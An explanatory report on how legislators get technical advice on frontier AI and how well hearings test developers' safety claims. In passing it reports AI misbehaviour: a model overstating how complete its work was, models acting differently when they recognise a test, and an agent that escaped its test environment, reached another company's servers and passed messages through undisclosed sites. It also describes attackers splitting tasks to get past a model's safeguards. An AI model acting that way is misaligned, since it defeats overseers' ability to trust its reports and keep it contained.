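# How legislatures get technical advice on frontier AI, and whether their hearings test developers' safety claims

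## Why do AI developers know more than the legislators who question them?

Legislatures decide how far the law should restrict artificial intelligence, and since 2023 committees in Washington, London and other capitals have questioned AI company executives about it. Much of the questioning concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 these included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The companies tell the public that their models are safe enough to release, but legislators usually lack the training to judge the technical evidence for this claim and usually cannot see most of it.

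People often confuse two separate problems, the expertise gap and the access gap. The expertise gap is that developers are better able than legislators to understand and judge technical evidence. The access gap is that developers can see evidence legislators can't, such as unreleased models, test logs and incident records.

### One safety claim and the evidence for it

A safety claim is a developer's statement that a model, or the way it is built and used, keeps some risk acceptably low. Some safety claims are vague. For example, Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises "robust safeguards for cybersecurity and biology", which are meant to stop people from using the model for cyberattacks or for building bioweapons. Nobody can check whether the safeguards are robust without knowing what would count as failure.

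Other claims are specific enough to check, at least in principle. Developers make many of them in system cards, which report a model's safeguards and evaluations at release. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, states that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the company's threshold for automated AI research and development. (Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and goes only to vetted users.) The worry is that an AI system able to do AI researchers' work could speed up progress enough to threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five),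 or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to automated research.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not close to replacing its staff, especially the senior ones, based mostly on their experience of using it in their daily work before release. The model often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was and ignored key instructions. On Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks into one score, Mythos 5.1 got 161.98, against 160.73 for Claude Opus 5, the company's previous best. On CoBench, an internal test, the model gets a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a fault that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its staff would score at least 85 percent, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. The company's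 internal measures of research speed showed no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI.

METR also examined Mythos 5.1 as an outside evaluator, a non-governmental organisation that tests models or investigates incidents at companies it does not belong to. It had ten business days of access and ran three sets of tasks, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. However, the model's result in a contest to speed up the training of a small language model was consistent with an above-trend rise in some relevant skills.

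An outsider who wanted to judge the claim would need to see roughly the following.

| Evidence | Public in the system card | Not public there |
|---|---|---|
| How the model did in staff's daily work | A general account of its weaknesses | The individual cases |
| The pace of Anthropic's research over time | The conclusion that AI has not caused a sustained doubling | Many of the measures, which Anthropic treats as sensitive |
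| CoBench results | A comparison with earlier models, and the 85 percent mark | The problems and the company records behind them |
| The capability index | The score, its margin of error and the trend | The full set of internal results that feed it |
| METR's examination | METR's summary of its findings | The questionnaire answers, the interview and a further source that METR could not disclose |

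A legislator would also want to know whether the threshold is the right one. Anthropic wrote it, and the company's *Risk Report* (2026), the longer August document on which the card builds, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among recent changes to its policy.

### Why closing one gap leaves the other open

An excellent machine-learning researcher hired by a legislator would quickly notice that the margin of error on the index, from 158.20 to 169.00, is far wider than the difference between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. The researcher would also notice that Anthropic, in the summary at the front of the card, correctly calls METR's findings consistent with its own assessment, but that METR states in a footnote that it did not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold. A hurried reader could take the summary to mean that an independent body had audited the claim. The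 researcher would then ask how Anthropic separated AI's contribution to its research speed from that of more computing power or more staff, but could not find out, because Anthropic has redacted the measures needed to answer that question.

Experienced readers of system cards have the same problem, because they can dispute a company's reasoning but cannot settle the dispute from the public text. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, and cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examined what its card discloses about the model's ability to recognise a test. In 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judge model found that this recognition had shaped something the model did, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The card gave cheema little basis for estimating how far, or in which direction, it changed the model's behaviour, and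 so how much to trust the audit. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each of these cards at length, was blunter in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), where "We Are Being Gaslit Here" is the heading of the section on automated-research risk.

If Anthropic gave a legislator all its records, with no redactions, the legislator would have charts of research output, graded transcripts and staff complaints about the model, but no way to tell whether 85 percent is a sensible mark on CoBench. Anthropic warns that its indicators lag, so it would have trouble detecting a very recent acceleration. A legislator without technical help would probably have to ask the company what its records mean.

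At present, developers decide which people with technical skill get access to their internal material. For an earlier risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic showed the redacted text to its technical employees and promised to show it to some external reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. When Claude reached the open internet by mistake during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic signed an agreement that gave METR wide access to the transcripts. Companies have reason to withhold some of this material from the public, since rivals could presumably learn from a company's measures of its own research. But neither arrangement gave a legislature a say in who would see the material.

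### How much legislators have to keep up with

For most legislators, AI is one subject among dozens. When Transformer, an AI policy publication, published *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, legislators in 48 US states had introduced 1,346 AI bills so far in 2026. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* put the total at 1,208 for all of 2025 and 634 for 2024. Trackers differ in what they count as an AI bill, so the comparison is rough, but the number is clearly rising. Babwah Brennen (2026) reported in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* that more than 100 of the 2026 bills had become law by 1 July.

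Many of these bills require no knowledge of frontier models. The largest group in 2025, a fifth of the total, dealt with government's own use of AI, according to a University of Florida analysis published by the American Enterprise Institute. Others require a great deal of technical knowledge. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a nearly 270-page draft law on frontier models.

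Developers have more technical experts because they can pay for them. Congress cannot match the salaries and stock that Google, OpenAI or Anthropic offer, according to Transformer. Its committees have 33 percent fewer staff than in 1994, and the agencies that support it have 39 percent fewer, according to R Street Institute's *Republicans' cognitive dissonance about Congress*. One of those agencies, the Office of Technology Assessment, closed in 1995. The Congressional Research Service, another support agency, told a House panel in June 2026 that $1.6 million would help it hire AI-focused staff and obtain a specialised model, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation who helps train congressional staff, told Transformer that aides come to him saying their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them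 no other direction.

Kevin Kosar, a senior fellow at AEI, pointed out in the same article that legislators are amateurs by design. Voters send people from different trades and places to represent them, and nobody should expect a former teacher or farmer to know how to grade a model's transcripts. The expertise gap between legislators and developers therefore depends partly on who advises the legislators.

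Nobody seems to have measured how wide the knowledge gap is, and there appears to be no published test of what members of Congress or their staff know about AI. Surveys in this area ask for opinions. In the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), 57 percent of aides wanted a mixture of federal and state regulation, which doesn't show whether they could follow a system card. The remaining evidence is anecdotal. A trainer from the POPVOX Foundation, which teaches congressional offices to use AI tools, told AEI that some staff were very comfortable with the tools and others had never used them.

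Some members and staff have begun using chatbots to draft amendments and prepare questions for hearings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported this in August, after an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna had pasted a chatbot's answer, including its time-stamp, into the public record of a defence bill. Luna said that her aide preferred Claude. An aide who uses Claude to draft questions for Anthropic is relying on the witness's own product, though the questions may well be better as a result. Staff can use a chatbot to learn what a confidence interval is, but not to obtain the redacted measures.

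### How a hearing works

At a hearing, a committee of legislators takes evidence from witnesses, usually in public. In the US Congress, the committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, sets the subject and invites most of the witnesses. House rules entitle the minority to call its own witnesses, though it often gets only one. Company executives mostly appear by invitation, although committees can also subpoena them. They submit a written statement, summarise it aloud in about five minutes, and then answer questions from one member at a time, with the parties alternating.

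Each member typically has five minutes for questions and answers. House committees may allow longer questioning, up to an hour in total, split equally between the parties. Senate committees set their own limits, often between five and seven minutes. If a witness takes ninety seconds over each answer, a member can ask about three questions in five minutes. Members can send written follow-up questions afterwards.

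That is enough time for a testing question, which names a specific safety claim and asks what evidence supports it, what its limits are or who checked it. A member could ask Anthropic whether METR had verified that Mythos 5.1 stays below the company's threshold. By METR's own account, the accurate answer would be no, and the member could then ask who had. But the member has to know about the footnote beforehand, and the next member to ask questions may choose a different subject.

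Discussions in Congress range widely. At a roundtable of a House Oversight subcommittee on 16 April 2026, which was not a formal hearing, members raised sexual deepfakes, energy use, the war with Iran and the chance of a model refusing military orders on moral grounds. Many were uneasy about Anthropic's recent announcement that its Mythos model could break into major institutions' systems. Representative Eli Crane asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an account on Representative Dave Min's website. Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, replied that he did not think AI was going to kill us. Crane's question was reasonable for an elected representative to ask, but it invited an opinion, which Atkinson gave.

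Committees may put witnesses under oath, and some in Congress do so routinely while others rarely do. The oath matters less than it seems to, because a knowing and material falsehood in a congressional investigation is a federal crime even without one. Neither the oath nor this law does much about an accurate answer that leaves out inconvenient facts. A member needs expertise to notice the omission and access to the missing information to fill it.

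In the British House of Commons, select committees do most of the questioning of outside witnesses. A typical committee has about eleven members from several parties, who agree on what to investigate and whom to invite. Witnesses commonly sit for an hour or more, and members tend to divide the topics among themselves, so one member has time to pursue a point through several answers. Select committees can put witnesses under oath but seldom do. The longer exchanges make it easier to press a witness who gives a vague reply, but they don't give the committee any more documents.

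The purpose of the session matters too. A hearing on a bill concerns a proposed law, so members ask what its wording would do and whether the company supports it, and a company's test results come up only in passing. An oversight hearing looks at how an agency has carried out the law or how a company or industry has behaved. Here the safety claim can itself be the subject. (In the Commons the two jobs mostly fall to different bodies, with public bill committees examining proposed laws.)

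### What makes advice useful to a legislature

Legislators cannot become machine-learning researchers, so they depend on advice. A widely used test of such advice comes from environmental research. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003) argued in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* that scientific knowledge is more likely to affect decisions when it is salient, credible and legitimate all at once. Salient advice bears on the user's decision and arrives in time for it. Credible advice rests on sound evidence and argument. Legitimate advice comes from a process that the people affected regard as fair and unbiased.

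The authors drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a later paper on warnings of eruptions. A companion paper by Cash, Clark, Alcock and others covers American water management, international farm research, El Niño forecasts and North Atlantic fisheries. None of these involves a legislature facing a company that holds most of the evidence, so the test may need some adapting. Credibility in particular depends on access here, because even the most careful adviser cannot give a well-founded opinion on Anthropic's research speed without having seen the measures.

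Cash, Clark and colleagues also found that efforts to raise one of the three qualities usually weaken the others. An Anthropic engineer could explain the Mythos claim better than anyone, but would have the hardest time persuading a sceptical committee that they were neutral. An aide's memo written the night before a hearing would be relevant, but there would be little time to check it. A panel of experts with opposing views might produce something both sound and fair, but it could easily take longer than the ten weeks or so between Anthropic publishing the Mythos 5.1 card and replacing the model. The same trade-off appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), where Erica Goldman applies the test to the Office of Technology Assessment. She concludes that the office won credibility and legitimacy, because both parties came to trust it, but never salience,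 because too few members used it.

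## Who tells legislators about AI, and what do they learn from it?

Companies supply more witnesses to congressional hearings on AI than any other group. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics, counts 102 witnesses at AI-related hearings in 2025, with 37 percent from industry and 15 percent from academia. The total was five in 2017. It jumped in 2023, dropped in 2024 and then recovered, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, the web version of the report's policy chapter.

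Stanford HAI reports that industry's share of witnesses nearly tripled from 13 percent, but that starting figure can't describe the five witnesses of 2017, since one witness would be 20 percent of them. The headline figures also come without a definition of an AI-related hearing, so they might include sessions on chip exports or AI in hospitals, which would tell a legislator little about whether a frontier model is safe.

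In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) categorised by hand the 21 witnesses at six "Oversight of AI" hearings, which a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach writes that ten of sixteen participants came from industry, which doesn't match the accompanying list. In the list, eight people (38 percent) belong only to the technology industry. Three more have ties to both industry and research, and another two used to work in industry, so the industry total could be as high as thirteen.

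Only two of the eight industry witnesses, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, ran companies whose main business was building frontier models. The others came from IBM, Nvidia, Microsoft and three smaller firms that testified about election deepfakes. Most of the eight could not have described first-hand how a frontier developer tests its models.

A witness's employer is also a poor guide to what the witness will argue. Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025) reports that the Republican witnesses at a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing in September 2025 came from two think tanks and a university, and argued that federal law should override state AI laws. A count by affiliation would put none of them under industry. One of the three, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, was also on the witness list for a House Energy and Commerce hearing that May, along with the US Chamber of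 Commerce. R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory 'squeeze' on AI innovation* calls the witnesses on that panel pro-industry in its title, and mentions one witness for the Democrats who would defend the states.

### What research on hearings has found

Businesses make up a smaller share of witnesses at hearings on other subjects. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You studied 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018. They sorted the witnesses into 18 types by matching their employers against lists of organisations, such as lobbying clients, political donors and federal agencies, and cleaning the results by hand. Federal officials made up 25 percent of the witnesses, corporations, trade associations and farm groups 17 percent, and think tanks and universities 8 percent. Industry's share at AI hearings is therefore about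 twice its usual share, and officials, normally the largest group, are not the largest there.

The political scientist Kevin Esterling distinguishes analytical discourse, meaning falsifiable statements about a policy, from discourse based on experience and anecdote. Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5.1 falls below a defined threshold is closer to analytical discourse, while its phrase "robust safeguards" fits neither category. Ban and colleagues estimated how much analytical information each type of witness gives, using House hearing transcripts from 1997 to 2016. They calculated what share of each witness's words came from a list of terms associated with reasoning and seeking information.

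Officials and researchers scored highest, and private citizens and religious groups lowest. The gap is modest, since an official would use only about 32 more of the listed terms than a citizen in an average testimony of 1,923 words. The method measures vocabulary, so it doesn't show whether a statement is true or complete. A well-prepared executive could score highly while leaving out an important test result.

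The same study found that when a hearing has no bill attached, committees call relatively more officials, researchers and corporations, apparently because they are still learning about the subject. Once there is a bill, they call more trade associations, unions and membership groups, who can tell them how much support it has. Many AI hearings, including most of those Leach studied, have explored the subject in general. That alone would bring in more companies and professors, whether or not the companies tried to get invited.

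House committees also choose experts partly by which political side they are on. When the president's party doesn't control the House, officials' share of witnesses falls by 2.6 percentage points and researchers' share rises by two points, about a fifth of its usual level.

Perhaps the most useful result for AI comes from a study of what happened after Congress lost its in-house advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Ban and colleagues compared the two House committees that had used the office most with the other committees, and found that the share of witnesses from universities and think tanks in those two committees fell by at least 24 percent. They suggest that a committee needs some expertise of its own to find and prepare expert witnesses. Two committees are little evidence, and Republican leaders cut committee staff in the same year, so the study can't isolate the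 effect of losing the office. But the explanation is plausible, and if it is right, committees that lack much of the expertise they need will also be bad at choosing people to provide it.

The data end in 2018, before Congress held any hearing on frontier models. The findings about invitations probably still hold for AI, because chairs have the same powers and much the same motives. The finding that officials give the most analytical information is less likely to hold. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, runs veterans' hospitals and keeps their records, so its officials know things that members need. But a frontier model's records belong to its developer, and government officials may have seen little more of them than the committee has.

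Ju Yeon Park, one of the three authors, had earlier used the same transcripts to build a grandstanding score, which measures how strongly a member's statement conveys a political message. Low-scoring statements were mostly procedural or requests for information. The score can therefore help distinguish grandstanding from questioning, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of questions. "What good could AI do?" would presumably get a low score, and so would a probing question about a particular evaluation.

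*C-QUERI* (2025) may eventually help researchers distinguish when members deliberate from when they signal to their party. It splits the transcripts of 16,130 hearings into separate questions and answers, but it covers only transcripts available by April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Congress publishes official transcripts between two months and two years after a hearing, and in two years a developer may have replaced the model under discussion several times.

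### Meetings behind closed doors

Much of what legislators hear about AI never gets into a transcript. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, argued that ordinary committee hearings weren't enough for AI, and he and three colleagues held nine private "AI Insight Forums" for senators. *2023's most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023) puts the number of guests at 165.

More than 65 senators came to the first forum, where the 22 guests included Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. Miller (2023) reports in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* that the organisers allowed no questions, and estimates that around 60 percent of the guests were well-known figures from big technology companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained beforehand that the companies could lobby Congress "without anybody to push back against them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade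 of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*. Schumer replied that the group was balanced, and pointed to the ethicists, academics, labour leaders and civil rights organisations on the list, according to Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023).

Later forums were more mixed. Over the first six, Miller counted 44 guests from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (in which she included think tanks and unions) and 14 from academia. That was roughly the same mix as at public hearings on AI. Industry was again in the majority at the last forum, on national security, where technology and defence companies far outnumbered the two civil liberties groups and one union.

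| Count | Who it covers | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban and colleagues | Witnesses at congressional hearings on all subjects, 1960–2018 | 17% (all business) | 8% (with think tanks) |
| Leach | 21 witnesses at six Senate AI hearings, 2023–24 | 38% (technology industry only) | 19% (no industry tie listed) |
| Miller | 108 guests at the first six closed forums, 2023 | 41% | 13% |
| Stanford HAI | 102 witnesses at AI-related hearings, 2025 | 37% | 15% |

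Privacy seems to have improved the conversation, at least for some participants. Mike Capps, the head of an AI company called Howso, told Lazzaro that the senators' questions were strong and well informed, that around 80 staff members were taking notes and that nobody was trying to score partisan points on television. This is one executive's account. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, told Miller that the fourth forum, where sixteen people shared two hours, didn't leave enough time to return to discrimination in banking.

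The eighth forum dealt with catastrophic risk. Schumer opened it by giving each of the seventeen guests thirty seconds to state their probability of doom. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said afterwards that several people had answered zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. Russell had a position of his own, having signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and because the session was closed, nobody outside the room can check his account. Senators could also learn little from the answers, because Schumer asked for a number without the evidence behind it and they had no test result to compare it with.

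Smaller meetings leave even less of a record. Altman held a private dinner with lawmakers in 2023. Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought the friendliness of his Senate hearing showed how well such events worked (AI Now Institute, *Congress is racing to regulate AI*). She may be right, though senators who already liked Altman's message would have been friendly without the dinner.

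In a more serious case, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that an agent built on its GPT-5.6 model had found an unknown software flaw during an internal cybersecurity test, escaped from the test environment and reached the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A week later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* that Senator Mark Warner would meet Altman and the head of Nvidia, and that Warner's spokesperson wouldn't share the agenda.

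Altman met Senators Raphael Warnock and Bernie Moreno on 29 July. He told reporters that he was in Washington to talk about OpenAI's upcoming models and that the hack had come up "a little bit" (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models*). Even if the senators asked good questions about how the agent got out, other members can't build on the answers, and outside experts can't point out what was missing from them.

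Senator Bernie Sanders took the opposite approach to choosing speakers. He invited senators of both parties to a private one-hour briefing on 16 September 2026 with three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who has become one of its best-known critics; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. No one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Cotra could give senators a technical account of a company's failure from someone who doesn't work there, which they seldom get. But this list of speakers also included no one to argue the opposing view.

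### Lobbying and company briefings

Companies also pay lobbyists to talk to legislators. According to Transformer, Meta spent $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent $6 million combined. These totals include lobbying on all subjects, and Meta and Google lobby on many issues besides AI, so the totals don't show that Meta puts more effort into AI policy than OpenAI does.

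The consumer group Public Citizen tried to isolate AI lobbying by searching lobbying records for related keywords. *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* reports that this lobbying rose sharply in 2023 after four fairly level years, and that technology companies made up only 16 percent of the clients. A keyword search counts a client that mentions AI once the same as one that lobbies only on AI. Still, the result suggests that most organisations lobbying on AI use the technology or are affected by it, and would have little to say about a frontier model's safety tests.

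Transformer reports that offices without their own experts rely on company-sponsored briefings for technical questions. Even some independent training programmes include trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. A good briefing can narrow the expertise gap, since an engineer can teach an aide in an hour what an evaluation is and why a model might behave differently when it recognises one. But the company decides which evaluations to show, so it controls how far the briefing narrows the access gap.

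### Should legislators rely on what companies tell them?

AI companies know things that nobody else does. Only OpenAI's engineers could have told a committee in July how the agent's test environment was set up, and only Anthropic's can tell it what the redacted measures of research speed contain. A committee that refused to hear developers would have to discuss their models from published summaries and rumour.

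However, a company may not disclose everything it knows, and its first account may be incomplete. In early September, six research groups reported that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten more sites to pass messages, none of them previously disclosed, according to Stan. It is unclear whether OpenAI knew about these sites in July. Either way, a senator who relied on the company's account that month would have underestimated the extent of what happened. Testimony from developers is necessary here, but someone outside the company needs to check it.

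A second advantage of testimony is that lying to a congressional investigation is punishable, which makes a hearing more reliable than a press release. But the law does little about predictions or omissions. No prosecutor could have disproved Altman's 2023 statement to senators that OpenAI hoped to build tools that would one day help to cure cancer. The law probably doesn't cover a private conversation in a senator's office either, since it applies to committee investigations. So a legislator has reason to trust an executive's public testimony more than the same executive's private briefing, even if the briefing is franker.

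Whoever chooses the witnesses largely chooses the message, which is one objection to industry testimony but applies to every kind of witness. The Republican panel of September 2025 included no companies, and Sanders's panel included only people worried about AI. The remedy is to have someone present who can contradict the speaker. A rival company can sometimes do this, and so can an independent investigator such as Cotra.

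Leach makes a subtler objection, that senators adopted the industry's view of AI but dropped its caveats. Altman had said that OpenAI's systems couldn't yet do anything about cancer or climate change. At the next hearing Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, spoke of AI's "enormously productive uses" and gave curing cancer as an example. Leach thinks senators picked up the belief that AI can't be stopped in a similar way, and that it led Blumenthal to dismiss the idea of a pause.

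The examples don't all support this. Leach quotes William Dally of Nvidia saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. The most extravagant promise in Leach's material, that general-purpose AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion, came from Russell, an academic who thinks AI may be catastrophic. Leach shows that senators and executives talked about AI in similar terms. It is much harder to establish who got the terms from whom, because that would require knowing what the senators believed beforehand.

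West makes a related criticism in an AI Now Institute article. She says executives encourage the idea that AI is too difficult for Congress, which she calls "a convenient narrative" because it moves accountability from elected officials to the industry. The idea is partly true, since system cards, for example, are hard to read. But that difficulty is as much a reason for legislators to hire technical staff as to leave AI to the companies.

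The most obvious objection to industry testimony is that companies have money at stake. Hammond's example in Transformer is Nvidia, which has plenty of chip experts and a clear commercial interest in the rules on chip sales. Critics have commitments too, and Tegmark has spent years arguing for caution. A legislator facing an unfamiliar technical claim usually doesn't know enough about the size and direction of a bias to allow for it, even if, as defenders of industry testimony can point out, everybody knows that companies have an interest. Kosar told Transformer that it helps to have a broker who can make legislators understand "what they're not being told".

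The speaker's interest matters less when the claim is specific and the evidence is available. If Anthropic gives a committee the CoBench problems and the model's answers, a competent adviser can check the score without judging Anthropic's motives. But if an executive says only that the company takes safety seriously, the committee has only those motives to judge by. Industry testimony is therefore most useful for facts that someone can later verify. It is least useful on whether a risk is acceptable, because the company is then judging its own case.

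### The companies' warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly warning about the dangers of AI, and Altman addressed the UN Security Council on the subject. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites experts, analysts and former government evaluators who thought the companies seemed to be seeking public favour. These critics also thought the companies wanted to set the terms for their own safety protocols while the market remained unregulated.

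Legislators had good reason to take the warnings at face value. A company that calls its own product dangerous risks frightening customers and inviting regulation. The warnings also came two months after OpenAI's agent broke into another company's servers. Legislators who dismissed every such warning as marketing would have ignored some of the best-informed people in the field.

The suspicion that companies exaggerate danger to get rules that keep competitors out is also old, and not everyone shares it. Some guests raised it at the eighth Insight Forum, and the group quickly rejected it, attendees told Miller. However, the group included a co-founder of Anthropic and OpenAI's head of preparedness. A company that expects regulation anyway also has much to gain from helping to write it, so warning of danger may harm its interests less than it seems.

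Both sides could be right, because a warning usually combines a claim that the technology is dangerous with a claim that a particular remedy would deal with the danger. Only OpenAI has the logs from the breach, which are evidence of the danger, and a committee can ask to see them. But the logs aren't evidence that companies should design their own safety protocols. On that question OpenAI is one interested party among many, and its agent's escape is no reason for legislators to give its opinion extra weight.

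## Do members of the US Congress test companies' safety claims?

A public hearing gives legislators a rare chance to check a company's claims in front of people who could contradict them. Whether they use that chance depends on what they ask. Four features help to identify a question that tests a claim: the member names a specific claim, asks for the evidence behind it, asks who checked it, and follows up on the answer. "Is your AI safe?" has none of these features. A member would cover all four by asking how often a named safeguard failed in the company's latest tests, who outside the company saw the results, and then why the answer covered only one kind of attack.

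Each mark makes it harder to give an empty answer. An executive can answer a general question with a general reassurance, but has to confirm, correct or avoid a specific claim. Asking for evidence helps show whether a company has results or only good intentions. Asking who checked the results matters because companies themselves run many of the tests they cite. Witnesses usually prepare for the first question on a subject, so a follow-up often gets a more informative answer.

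The marks are only an aid to reading transcripts, not an established measure, and two careful readers could disagree about whether a question meets them. A member could also satisfy all four while asking about something trivial.

### One member's five minutes

On 17 December 2025, two subcommittees of the House Homeland Security Committee held a joint hearing on AI, quantum computing and cybersecurity. One witness was Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for national security risks in the company's models. Anthropic had recently reported that a group sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party had used Claude to automate most of a spying campaign. Graham said the company detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity and then responded swiftly, according to Rev's transcript, *Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*.

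This is a safety claim because it implies that Anthropic's monitoring catches serious misuse early enough to limit the damage. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, was the only member to suggest that two weeks was slow. He asked six questions, not counting his rephrasing of one, in a round that lasted just over five minutes.

| Magaziner's question, in short | Names a claim | Asks for evidence | Asks who checked | Follows up |
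|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone want to defend selling advanced chips to China? | No | No | No | No |
| Did Anthropic take about two weeks to notice the attack? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Why so long, what did you learn, and how will you be faster next time? | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Did the attackers get help by posing as defenders? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Shouldn't a request like that raise a flag? | No | No | No | Yes |
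| What regulation would ensure adequate guardrails? | No | No | No | No |
| **Total** | **2** | **1, in part** | **0** | **2** |

The third question is only partly a request for evidence, because reasons for a delay don't show that the two-week figure is right. Still, it drew one of the hearing's most concrete answers. Graham said the attackers had disguised where their activity came from, split the work into pieces that looked harmless individually, and deceived the model into treating the work as ethical.

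Graham didn't say how Anthropic would detect the next attack sooner, and Magaziner didn't return to the point. Magaziner also didn't ask when the two weeks began. They began with the first activity that Anthropic confirmed as offensive, so the group may have started using Claude earlier.

Magaziner's remark that such a request should raise a flag was sensible, but honest security staff ask models for the same help with their own systems, so flagging every such request would catch many of their requests too. A member who knew this could have asked what share of these requests Anthropic reviews and how many turn out to be malicious. Magaziner moved on to regulation before Graham could reply, and Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, answered by describing Google's own security framework. By then Magaziner's time was up, and he had spent more than half of it on chip exports.

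This was the best round of the hearing by the four marks, so it isn't typical. It shows that a member without technical training can get a company to explain in about two minutes how attackers got past its safeguards, but not how often members manage this or whether the explanation was complete. Splitting the third question into its parts would raise the count from six to eight.

### Altman in 2023 and 2025

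Altman first testified to Congress on 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the industry, and Christina Montgomery of IBM. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Blumenthal, the chair, said the aim was to "demystify and hold accountable" the new technologies and avoid some of the mistakes of the past, and Senator Josh Hawley compared AI's destructive potential to that of the atomic bomb.

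Altman proposed independent audits and a new agency to license the most capable models. Blumenthal asked whether independent laboratories should give models scorecards, like the nutrition labels on food, and Altman liked the idea. Blumenthal was asking who should check models in the future, not who had checked GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's newest model.

Two years later, Altman took a different position at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025, called "Winning the AI Race". He testified alongside Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Michael Intrator of the data centre company CoreWeave. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that Altman called proposals to make developers vet their systems before release "disastrous" for the industry, but still favoured "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

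The two positions are hard to reconcile, since an agency can hardly use licences to enforce safety standards if nobody has to vet the models first. Altman may have had good reasons to change his mind. A senator could have asked what OpenAI had learned about its models since 2023 that made vetting unnecessary, and what evidence it had.

The first two senators to question Altman didn't ask this. Tim Sheehy joked that he slept better knowing the witnesses were "behind the wheel", and asked each of them what they needed from the government, in five words or fewer. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, asked for a yes or no on whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) should set standards. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful", and the other three witnesses said yes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). Cantwell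 then asked those three to say more. Altman's reasons would have been more informative, because he was the only dissenter and the only witness whose main business was building frontier models.

Lima-Strong reports that other senators asked Altman about specific proposals for regulation, which he repeatedly rejected. Their questions put his opposition on record, but asking whether a witness supports a rule is different from asking for evidence that the rule is unnecessary.

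Lisa Blunt Rochester came closer to testing a claim when she asked Altman about OpenAI's reorganisation and whether the company would honour the statements in its charter (Office of Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, *Senator Blunt Rochester Questions OpenAI CEO Sam Altman During Commerce Hearing*, 2025). A charter is at least a published text to which a member can hold a company. John Curtis used his time to recommend Utah as a place for AI infrastructure and to raise the cost of energy, according to his office's *Senator emphasizes Utah as a destination for AI infrastructure*.

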